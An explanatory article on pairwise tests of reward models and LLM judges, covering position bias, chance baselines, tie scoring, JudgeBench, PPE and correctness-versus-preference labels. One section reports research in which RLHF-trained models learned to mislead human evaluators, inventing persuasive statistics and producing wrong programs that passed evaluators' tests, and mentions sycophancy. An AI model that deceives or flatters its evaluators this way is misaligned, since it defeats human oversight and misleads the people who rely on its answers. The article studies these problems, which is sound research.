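# Pairwise tests for reward models: picking the correct response and picking the response people prefer

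## Reward models, judges and the two kinds of pairwise test

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers of large language models (LLMs) use reward models in place of human raters because training a chatbot takes far more ratings than people could supply. They collect some human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to score everything else. An LLM judge does a similar job, but it reads two responses to the same prompt and writes which one is better.

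Because reward models and judges are stand-ins, researchers have to check how good they are, usually with a pairwise test. A researcher gathers prompts with two responses each, labels the better response in each pair, and counts how often the reward model or judge ranks that response higher. The label can come from an objective check, such as the known answer to a maths problem, or from a person who read both responses and chose one. The two kinds of label sometimes conflict, and researchers disagree about which should count.

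### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The usual way to build a reward model is to copy an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe this design in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, which also introduces RewardBench, an early test set for reward models. The training data are comparisons between pairs of responses. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), people could also rate each response on a scale, but pairwise comparison is among the simplest and most common forms of feedback.

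The best-known method for training a reward model comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT models. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model learned from many labels that another contractor might have reversed.

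The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, handles this by treating each choice as a matter of probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The predicted probability that a person picks A is then exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons, which pushes the scores of chosen responses up and those of rejected responses down.

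The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. A single score therefore means nothing by itself, and the InstructGPT researchers had to set a zero point by hand before they used theirs.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to maximise as

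average reward − λ × KL(current model, starting model)

The KL term measures how far the language model's distribution over responses has moved from where it began, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty limits movement because the reward model is only a proxy for response quality, and a language model that moves far enough may produce responses that score well but aren't good. In best-of-N, a developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training.

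Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues explain that the trained model still defines an implicit reward. This reward equals β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to response y for prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β is a constant. The prompt term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, so a researcher can run a pairwise test on a DPO-trained model by comparing the two log ratios. RewardBench includes many such models.

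### Judges that write a verdict

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe three ways to use a language model as a judge. It can compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie; grade a single answer; or grade with a reference solution provided. Some judges are general chatbots prompted for the task, and others are trained further for it. A judge can also explain its verdict, while a bare score comes with no explanation. Judges and reward models overlap, since developers can also use a judge's verdicts in RLHF.

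For testing, the important difference is that a reward model scores each response separately, whereas a pairwise judge reads both, one after the other, and their order can change its verdict. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears.

To test position bias on hard cases, Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on each question to get two very similar answers, then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%, and most of the changed verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Those models are old, but newer ones can show the same bias. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *OSCAR* that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of judgements when it saw the same pairs in both orders. Judges can also favour the second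 position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude-Haiku-4.5's choice in 908 comparisons of text summaries, and in 794 of them it chose the second position both times.

Position bias does more harm when the responses are close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small or mid-sized models compare school texts that teachers had ranked for readability. When the order of the two texts was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict on 80% of all pairs, on 66% of the pairs closest in the teachers' ranking, and on 96% of those furthest apart. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet the rankings built from their verdicts matched the teachers' ranking about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69, respectively). So the verdicts of a judge with severe position bias can still contain a good deal of information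 about quality.

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders removes the advantage of either position, but it can also make the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. This happens because a judge with a strong pull towards the first position picks the second response only when that response is much better. Liu and colleagues show that, for nearly equal responses, the apparent sensitivity is the true sensitivity multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the share of first-position picks minus the share of second-position picks when quality is equal. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8 and appears to have 36% of its true sensitivity.

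### Pairwise accuracy and the source of the label

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the reward model or judge ranks the labelled winner higher. For n pairs, where w is the labelled winner and l the loser for prompt x,

accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[ r(x, w) > r(x, l) ]

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. For a judge, it equals 1 when the judge picks w. The formula depends only on the ranking, as Razin and colleagues point out, so a margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 10.

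The formula doesn't specify where the label comes from. To make a correctness pair, a researcher usually starts with questions that have known answers or unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one). A language model writes many responses to each question, and the researcher pairs one that passes the check with one that fails. To make a preference pair, a researcher shows someone two responses and records which one they choose. Much of this data comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, receive responses from two anonymous models and vote. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes both kinds of pair in one benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

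An invented example shows how the labels can differ. The prompt is "A jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" One response is just "$100." The other opens with a friendly remark, sets out two numbered steps under a heading, and ends with an offer to help with other discounts. It calculates 20% of $80 as $16, adds this to the sale price, and gives $96 in bold type. This polished response is wrong because the discount was 20% of the original price, not the sale price.

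A correctness test labels the plain response as the winner because $100 matches the known answer. In a preference test, the label depends on the voter. Someone who does the sum will probably pick the plain response, but someone who skims may well pick the polished one, with its visible working and warmer tone. If the voter picks the polished response, the two tests give the same pair opposite labels, and no reward model can be right on both.

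Style covers length, formatting and tone, which can change without changing whether an answer is correct. The $96 response has only style in its favour, but preference labels are more than correctness labels with errors in them. A request for a birthday toast has no answer to check, and two correct answers can't form a correctness pair even if one is much clearer. In such cases, a person's choice is the only label available.

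Some published tests mix the two sources. RewardBench pairs working code with buggy code, which tests correctness. But in parts of its safety section, the labelled winner is a refusal to answer a dangerous request, and that label depends on a view about how a model should behave.

### What a guesser would score

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what score guessing would get, which depends on the scoring rule. If each pair appears once, in a random order, any guesser gets 50% on average. This includes a judge that always answers "first", provided that the winner appears first half the time. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes an earlier version of its benchmark in which the correct response always came first. Most judges got a perfect 1.000 on that version, which reflected only the order of the responses.

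Many tests show a judge each pair in both orders and give credit only if it picks the labelled winner both times. A judge that picks at random each time scores 25% (½ × ½). A judge that always picks the first response scores 0%, because it picks the loser in one of the two orders. More generally, a judge that ignores content and picks the first response with probability p each time scores p × (1 − p), which is never above 25%. A judge that guesses once per pair and keeps the same choice in both orders, for instance by picking whichever response comes first alphabetically, scores 50%.

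| Guesser | One random order | Both orders, both verdicts must be right | Both orders, a split earns half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh coin flip for each verdict | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first response | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| One guess per pair, kept after the swap | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reward model with random scores | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A reward model that outputs a single score per response has no order effect, because it gives each response the same score in either position. Its chance level is 50% under all of these rules.

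*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of correctness pairs, uses the strict two-order rule but treats 50% as the random baseline. It describes most of the specially trained judges as significantly below random, including Prometheus2-7b at 35%, but a judge that flipped coins would score lower than that under this rule. The paper also compares judges with reward models. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62%, and its underlying language model, acting as a judge, scored 41%. Part of that gap probably comes from the rule, because the judge lost every pair on which its verdict reversed, a penalty that cannot apply to the reward model. The published totals do not show how large that part is.

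More options lower the chance level further. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs one correct response with three incorrect ones for most prompts, so a guess is right 25% of the time. This leaves a wider range of scores to separate weak reward models from strong ones.

### Ties

Either the label or the verdict can be a tie, and benchmarks differ in how they handle each. Frick and colleagues exclude pairs that the human voter called a tie from their accuracy figure. This is sensible because those pairs have no winner to find, but it means the figure covers only pairs on which the voter saw a difference.

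Papers differ in how they score a judge that declares a tie or reverses itself after a swap. Zheng and colleagues record a reversal as a tie. Tan and colleagues count a reversal or two ties as an error, but a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. Under this rule, a judge that picked at random among win, tie and loss each time would score 33%, because it would have one chance in nine of two wins and two in nine of a win and a tie. Liu and colleagues score a tie as one half when they fit their statistical model. Half credit for a split verdict would bring every guesser in the table back to 50%, but it would also hide the difference between a judge that is unsure and one that looks only at position.

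The treatment of ties and reversals can change the reported agreement rate substantially. On one set of first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time when Zheng and colleagues included ties and counted reversals as ties, and 85% of the time when they excluded both. Chance agreement was 33% with ties and 50% without. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), which tests judges on software tasks, also uses one third as the chance level when judges can declare a tie.

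Ties are less of a problem for reward models, because two responses rarely get exactly the same score. The accuracy formula uses a strict inequality, so equal scores count as a miss. A harder case is a prompt with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues wrote 102 such prompts. They check that every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and that the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model therefore loses credit if it strongly prefers "red" to "green".

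### Which label should count

Tan and colleagues argue that, when both responses follow the instructions, a correct one should always beat an incorrect one, and style should matter only when both are equally correct. Frick and colleagues, among others, take human preference as the standard, arguing that a reward model is worth using only if people like the responses of the model it helps to train. A third view is that picking the correct response and picking the preferred one are separate skills, in which case a reward model needs a separate score for each.

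## The view that correctness should come first

In October 2024, Tan and colleagues proposed with JudgeBench that responses be judged first on instruction following, then on factual and logical correctness, and then on style. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The response "Barcelona" is wrong, but it should beat the true statement "1+1=2" because it tries to answer the question. By the same order, "Madrid" should beat "Barcelona" even if it comes in a clumsy sentence.

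Few people would disagree about Madrid, but they do disagree about hard questions, where the case against preference labels depends on what raters can judge. Tan and colleagues argue that raters can easily see whether a response follows an instruction and whether they like its style. Checking a proof or a long program takes expertise and time that crowd workers don't have, so they may pick the response that is longer or sounds more plausible. A rater who does this has missed the error, not decided that style matters more than correctness. If this is right, preference labels on hard questions are often failed attempts to judge correctness, and a reward model trained on them will learn the same mistakes.

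Tan and colleagues ran no experiment on raters, so support for that claim has to come from other studies. Their contribution is a method for making pairs whose labels don't depend on a rater.

### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

JudgeBench follows the usual recipe for correctness pairs and adds steps that make the pairs harder and the labels cleaner.

1. Tan and colleagues took hard questions from three existing benchmarks: college-level exam questions with up to ten options (MMLU-Pro), logic puzzles and competition maths (LiveBench), and programming-contest problems (LiveCodeBench).
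2. One strong model, GPT-4o, answered each question several times. It wrote 7,000 responses to 1,400 exam questions, or five per question.
3. A program graded each response against the known answer or the tests. On exam questions, the prompt told GPT-4o to write its chosen letter five times in a row so that the program could find it.
4. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the exam, puzzle and maths responses a second time with the known answer in front of it. The researchers threw out any response on which the two grades differed.
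5. They dropped every question that GPT-4o had got right every time or wrong every time. Only 347 of the 1,400 exam questions survived this step.
6. They paired a correct response with an incorrect one for each remaining question, and cut the exam set at random to 11 pairs from each of 14 subjects.

The second grading removes formatting errors. In one case GPT-4o chose the right muscle in an anatomy question but wrote "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII", and the program marked it wrong. Without the second grading, that response would have been labeled "incorrect" in a pair because of a typo, and a judge could have earned credit just by spotting the typo.

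Dropping the questions a model always gets right or always gets wrong makes the test hard. Tan and colleagues reason that a model that solves a problem only some of the time will also struggle to tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones.

Using a single model for both responses keeps their style similar. If the correct response came from one model and the incorrect response from another, a judge could learn that the response with more headings, or the one closer to the judge's own style, tends to be correct. Two GPT-4o responses to the same question share a similar layout and tone, and differ mainly in their reasoning. Correct responses in JudgeBench average 562 tokens (word fragments) and incorrect ones 561.

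Even with equal averages, the two responses in a pair could differ greatly in length. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared lengths within each of the 350 pairs. The two responses were within about 15% of each other in 169 pairs and differed by a factor of two or more in only nine. When the lengths differed, the correct response was longer 49.7% of the time, so a judge that always picked the longer response would do no better than chance.

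The drawback is that the pairs are unusually hard for the model that wrote them. To measure this, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude-3.5-Sonnet's responses. Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge of GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own. The second set has a larger share of exam questions, but reweighting Claude's category scores to match would lower the 64.3% by only half a point. GPT-4o, however, did slightly worse on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), which the researchers attribute to Claude being the stronger model and making subtler mistakes. A judge's score on pairs it wrote is not comparable with other judges' scores on them.

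### Scores in 2024–25 and in late 2026

The table gives the make-up of the main set and some early scores. GPT-4o and o3-mini acted as judges and were prompted to write their own answer first. When prompted only for a verdict, GPT-4o scored 50.9%.

| Category | Pairs | GPT-4o | o3-mini, high effort | Five reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 50.7% | 67.5% | 56–63% |
| Reasoning | 98 | 54.1% | 89.8% | 53–69% |
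| Maths | 56 | 75.0% | 87.5% | 64–84% |
| Coding | 42 | 59.5% | 100% | 50–55% |
| All | 350 | 56.6% | 80.9% | 59–64% |

Extra reasoning helped o3-mini, which scored 70.6% at its lowest effort setting and ten points higher at its highest. Reward models, which score a response without writing out reasoning, did no better than chance on the 42 code pairs, and four of the five got exactly half right.

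With 350 pairs, sampling error alone is about five points either way, and it is far larger within a category. Tan and colleagues checked whether the set was big enough by increasing the knowledge pairs from 154 to 770. The ranking of six judges stayed the same, though individual scores moved by as much as four points.

Tan and colleagues conclude from these results that reward models generally do better than LLM judges. The two-order rule makes that comparison uneven, since only the judges can lose credit by reversing a verdict. A rough correction is possible for two 8-billion-parameter models from the developer Skywork, a judge that scored 53.4% and a reward model that scored 62.3%. The judge never declared a tie, and it reversed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs. Half credit for those pairs, which is what it would receive on average if it were shown each pair once in a random order, would raise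 its score to 62.9%, about the same as the reward model's.

By September 2026 the best judges were scoring close to the maximum. Li and colleagues ran fifteen LLM judges and two reward models on the same 350 pairs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 93.1%, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.4%, all with low reasoning effort and no written explanation. Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 71.1%.

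These figures come from one order per pair, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Requiring the correct choice in both orders would hardly affect GPT-6, whose choice changed with the order on only three pairs. It would still score at least 92%. The stricter rule would affect weaker judges much more. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.0%, but its choice changed on 99 pairs, so its score would probably fall by around 14 points. Newer models may also have seen some of these questions in training, since the benchmark had been public for two years.

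Using a single order makes the comparison with reward models fair, and the best judges lead the reward model by 22 points. But the reward model is small, and it beat Qwen3-32B (66.9%), a judge four times its size that ran with reasoning turned off.

A perfect JudgeBench score wouldn't show that a judge follows the order of criteria that Tan and colleagues propose, because style barely differs within the pairs and the judge never has to choose between a correct response and a better-looking one. Li and colleagues tested this with RM-Bench, which contains each better and worse answer in three styles, from concise to detailed and formatted. When the styles matched, GPT-6 scored 91.8% and the Skywork reward model 87.3%. When the worse answer was more elaborate, GPT-6 scored 90.1% and the reward model 70.6%. On these pairs, GPT-6 comes close to following the proposed order, but the reward model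 often prefers the worse answer when its style is more elaborate.

### How often people approve wrong answers

Some direct evidence supports the claim that people miss errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to decide whether a model's output was correct and compared their verdicts with known answers. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the answer a model had chosen, and the model's argument for it. In a programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write tests and run the program. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

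The researchers collected verdicts on outputs from a model before and after RLHF. They tried three rewards: a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers, a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and, for programming, a rule that accepts any program that passes the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
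|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in how often it was wrong. Overall approval of outputs rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

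Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not reward the right answer, only an argument that sounded good. The model in training could learn to be persuasive but not to be right, both because of these rewards and because its passage was cut so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from it.

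Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%. They retrained only this one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, but they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The original study's first author told them that the limited information was deliberate and followed earlier work with human judges. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper doesn't mention this. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object that the study provides little evidence of how often normal RLHF has this effect.

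That objection seems right for the rise after RLHF, but it largely doesn't affect the "before" figures, which matter more for the choice of labels. The evaluators had access to the passage and were trying to find the correct answer, with money at stake. No one asked them which output they liked. They were still wrong about 41–43% of the time, when guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The programmers, who had ten minutes and could run the code, were wrong 31% of the time. Their verdicts also correlated more strongly with the rule about the two easiest tests (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49).

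The time limits account for some of this. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, and few people can read that much carefully in three minutes. Chatbot Arena visitors have no such limit, but Wen and colleagues point out that they are anonymous and untrained, and often spend only a minute or so on a vote. The evaluators also judged one output at a time, whereas a person who sees a right and a wrong answer side by side may notice that they conflict and look harder. The most direct test of the claim would be to show crowd voters a correctness pair and record which response they pick, but neither Tan and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues did this.

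Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is another way a wrong answer can win approval. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. The study's main experiments used ordinary prompts, but the part with human subjects used a prompt that told the model to deceive them. That part is therefore evidence that a model told to deceive people can fool them, but weaker evidence about ordinary responses.

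### Errors in correctness labels

Correctness labels can mislead too, because checking the final answer doesn't test the reasoning behind it. This is a particular problem for JudgeBench's exam questions, because GPT-4o was prompted to give its best guess if it couldn't work out the answer. If GPT-4o guesses at random five times on a ten-option question, the chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. When that happens, the question stays in the pool, and the "correct" response in its pair is a lucky guess whose reasoning may be no better than that of the incorrect response.

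Models rarely guess completely at random, so lucky guesses must be less common than this worst case suggests. But dropping the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong leaves those it got right only some of the time, where lucky guesses are most likely. Lucky guesses are less of a problem for code, because a program that passes thorough tests works, whatever explanation comes with it.

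Li and colleagues' human check gives some idea of how many JudgeBench labels are doubtful. They compared GPT-6 with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict and no text. A team member reviewed all 84 JudgeBench pairs that at least one judge got wrong, plus seven controls, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. An LLM made a second pass, and one of the paper's authors settled the pairs where the two reviews differed.

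The reviewers clearly rejected the official label on only two of the 84 pairs. On many others they could not name a winner, usually because both responses seemed acceptable. GPT-6 had 24 errors against the official labels. The reviewers agreed with the label on five of these, agreed with GPT-6 on two, and found no clear winner on 17. The reviewers were members of the research team, not outside experts, and apart from the controls, they did not review the pairs that both judges got right. Even so, most of GPT-6's remaining "errors" seem to be pairs without a clear right choice, which leaves JudgeBench little room to separate the strongest judges.

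The doubtful pairs were more common among exam questions. The reviewers could not pick a winner on seven of the 22 knowledge pairs on which JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, but they picked one on all nine disputed coding pairs.

Other sets of correctness labels are much worse. HaluEval labels answers to questions about supplied documents as supported or made up. Li and colleagues reviewed 26 answers that both judges had apparently misjudged, and agreed with the judges on 24 of them. Correcting the labels raised GPT-6's measured accuracy on a sample of 240 answers from 86.7% to 98.3%.

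An objective check can also be too weak, and a weak check can reward much the same faults as a hurried rater does. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for passing the two easiest unit tests, and human approval went up but correctness did not. When they trained models on full correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

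Putting correctness first is also harder when responses are long. JudgeBench treats each response as right or wrong as a whole, which suits exam questions. But a page of medical advice may contain nine true statements and one false one, and putting correctness first doesn't settle whether that page should beat a vaguer one with no errors.

### If a program can label the pair, why use a judge?

A developer who has an answer key or unit tests can score a model's responses directly, and needs a judge only where no such check exists. By this argument, a high score on correctness pairs matters only if the judge can also pick the correct response to questions that a program can't mark.

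One reason to put correctness first is that many questions have a right answer that nobody has yet written down. When a user brings a new maths problem, the developer can sample a hundred solutions but has no answer key to mark them against. Tan and colleagues cite work in which repeated sampling solved more problems as long as a reliable checker could pick out the correct solution. Without such a checker, the benefit of sampling depends on how well the judge can pick out the correct solution, which is the same kind of task as in the benchmark but without an answer key.

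The skill does seem to carry over to similar test sets. GPT-6 scored 94.7% on 170 pairs from JudgeBench's Claude-written set and 88.2% on 400 correctness pairs from PPE. JEV trailed it by 10 points or more on both, as it had on the main set.

It is much less clear whether skill at picking correct responses carries over to essays, advice and ordinary conversation. Tan and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on JudgeBench closely follows its ability to answer the questions itself, and being able to solve a logic puzzle may not help much in judging a letter of condolence. Li and colleagues report some relevant results, although their study was not designed to test transfer. GPT-6 beat JEV by 14.6 points on JudgeBench, but on 318 everyday chat pairs from RewardBench, GPT-6 scored 86.5% and JEV 93.4%. On chat pairs from RM-Bench the two were about equal, with GPT-6 at 83.0% and JEV at 83.6%.

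They also asked three judges whether each of 200 free-form responses contained made-up claims, with no reference text to check against. Half of the responses were labeled as containing such claims, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | JudgeBench | Made-up claims, no reference text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | 56.0% |
| JEV | 78.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 54.0% |

The three judges' scores span 27 points on JudgeBench but less than three points here, where all three are close to guessing. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because the labels come from HaluEval, whose question-answering labels had turned out to be unreliable, and no judge can score well against labels that are often wrong.

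The chat results have a similar problem. The reviewers looked at 29 RewardBench pairs, from all categories, on which GPT-6 and JEV disagreed. They sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on five. GPT-6 led on the sample by 3.0 points by their judgements, but by only 1.3 points by the official labels. However, the reviewers' judgements were less stable on RewardBench, where the human reviewer and the LLM agreed on 58% of the pairs they reviewed, compared with 83.5% on JudgeBench.

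The view that correctness should come first is hard to test. Finding out whether skill on checkable questions carries over to other questions requires labels for those other questions, and people must supply them when no program can. One possible solution is to use people who work more slowly and carefully. In Wen and colleagues' study, the answer key for the reading task came from three to five readers per question with no time limit, and the researchers treated it as the truth when they marked the three-minute verdicts.

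## The view that human preference is the standard

On this view, people should decide whether a reward model works, because it stands in for them. Frick and colleagues applied this standard to their own benchmark, PPE. They trained language models with nine different reward models, collected votes on the results, and checked which benchmark scores best predicted those votes.

Another argument for preference labels is that most requests have no answer key. Maths prompts are the easiest to check, but they make up only 16% of the Chatbot Arena prompts in PPE (2,564 of 16,038). A program could check some of the others, such as coding requests, but only if someone wrote the tests. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of training from comparisons, notes that its tasks have no unambiguous right answer, especially when two responses are similar.

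Votes also cover qualities that a correctness check ignores, such as tone, relevance and completeness. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 15 annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator said which response was better, or declared a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The annotators declared a tie on truthfulness in 72.4% of pairs, but on overall quality in only 13.8%. So in at least 58.6% of pairs (72.4 minus 13.8), they saw no difference in truthfulness and still preferred one response. The researchers favoured prompts that need no specialist knowledge, so such pairs are probably less common on hard questions.

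### PPE's preference pairs

PPE's preference pairs come from Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 votes so that 20 popular models appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and kept a random 16,038 of the rest. They favoured models that had already been through RLHF because they expected those models' responses to be harder for reward models to judge.

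The prompts span more than 121 languages, and 55% are in English. The researchers report 6,120 voters for the preference set, but they report the same number for the 12,190 votes in their training experiment. That number matches the experiment's reported average of 1.99 votes per person, so it may be a mistake for the preference set.

The main score is pairwise accuracy, excluding ties. The researchers also ranked the 20 models by each judge's choices and compared that ranking with the voters'. Judges do much better on this measure because random errors cancel out over thousands of pairs. GPT-4o matched 67.7% of individual votes, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the voters' ranking. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched 56.6% of votes, the lowest share of any judge, and its ranking still had a correlation of 0.95.

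This is a partial answer to the complaint that votes are noisy, since many noisy votes can still rank models reliably. But in RLHF a reward model has to score individual responses, and pairwise accuracy was the better predictor in the training experiment.

### PPE's correctness pairs

The correctness set draws on five existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (following instructions). Frick and colleagues built it in four steps.

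1. Four inexpensive models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) each answered up to 500 random prompts from each benchmark, 32 times per prompt.
2. A program marked every response right or wrong.
3. The researchers dropped prompts on which a model was right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, with exceptions for benchmarks with few answer options.
4. They kept up to 128 prompts per model and benchmark, which left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses. For the pairwise test, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response from the same model.

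The 10% limit is meant to remove lucky guesses, but it only partly does so. With 32 responses, a prompt is kept if at least four are right. A model that guesses at random among ten options reaches four about 40% of the time. With four options, as in GPQA, it does so about 97% of the time, so the filter removes almost no guessed questions. This may help explain why no judge scored above 63% on the GPQA pairs.

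Frick and colleagues include correctness pairs in a benchmark built around human preference because they assume that "expert humans would always prefer correct answers over incorrect ones". If so, the response that matches the answer key is the one a well-informed person would choose. They value correctness because they think informed people want it, whereas Tan and colleagues rank it above style as a matter of principle.

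They did not test the assumption on experts, and "always" may be too strong. An expert might prefer a clear proof with a small mistake in the last line to a correct answer that the model reached by luck. The assumption also covers only experts, and most Arena visitors are not experts on the question they ask.

### How judges scored on both sets

The table shows some of the scores as percentages; chance is 50%. The two LLM judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, used the better of two prompts.

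| Judge | Preference | Correctness, mean | Knowledge | Maths | Science | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3 | 68 | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.5 | 63 | 71 | 81 | 57 | 54 | 56 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 64 | 70 | 57 | 52 | 61 |
| Length rule (prefers the longer response) | 59.8 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 |
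| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 54 | 63 | 53 | 59 | 54 |

The leading judges all score about 65–69% on preference. The top score, 68.6%, came from combining several LLM judges. Mean correctness scores run from 56% to 69%, almost the same range as on preference. This excludes the length rule, which Frick and colleagues included as a baseline and which averaged 46%.

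The clearer difference is between subjects. On correctness pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86% for maths and 54% for code. On preference pairs, it scored 71.8% for maths and 68.1% for code. A judge's mean correctness score therefore depends a good deal on which subjects the researchers chose and how they weighted them.

The length rule's results raise problems for both kinds of label. On preference pairs, it beat five trained reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. On code correctness pairs, it scored 31%, so a rule that picked the shorter program would have scored about 69%, more than every judge in the published results except OffsetBias. The researchers describe correctness labels as naturally unbiased by style, which is true of the labels, but a judge can still score higher on the code pairs by favoring shorter programs.

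These scores all come from 2024 models. In later tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 scored 88.2% on 400 of PPE's correctness pairs, which shows that better judges could score much higher on the correctness set. On preference pairs, disagreement between voters limits how high any judge can score.

### The label ceiling

A judge that always picked the response most people prefer would still fail to match some preference labels, because each label records one person's choice and people disagree. The highest expected accuracy it could reach is called the label ceiling.

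To estimate it, suppose that every pair has a more popular response and that each person picks that response with probability p, independently of everyone else. Two people agree if both pick it or both reject it, so their agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

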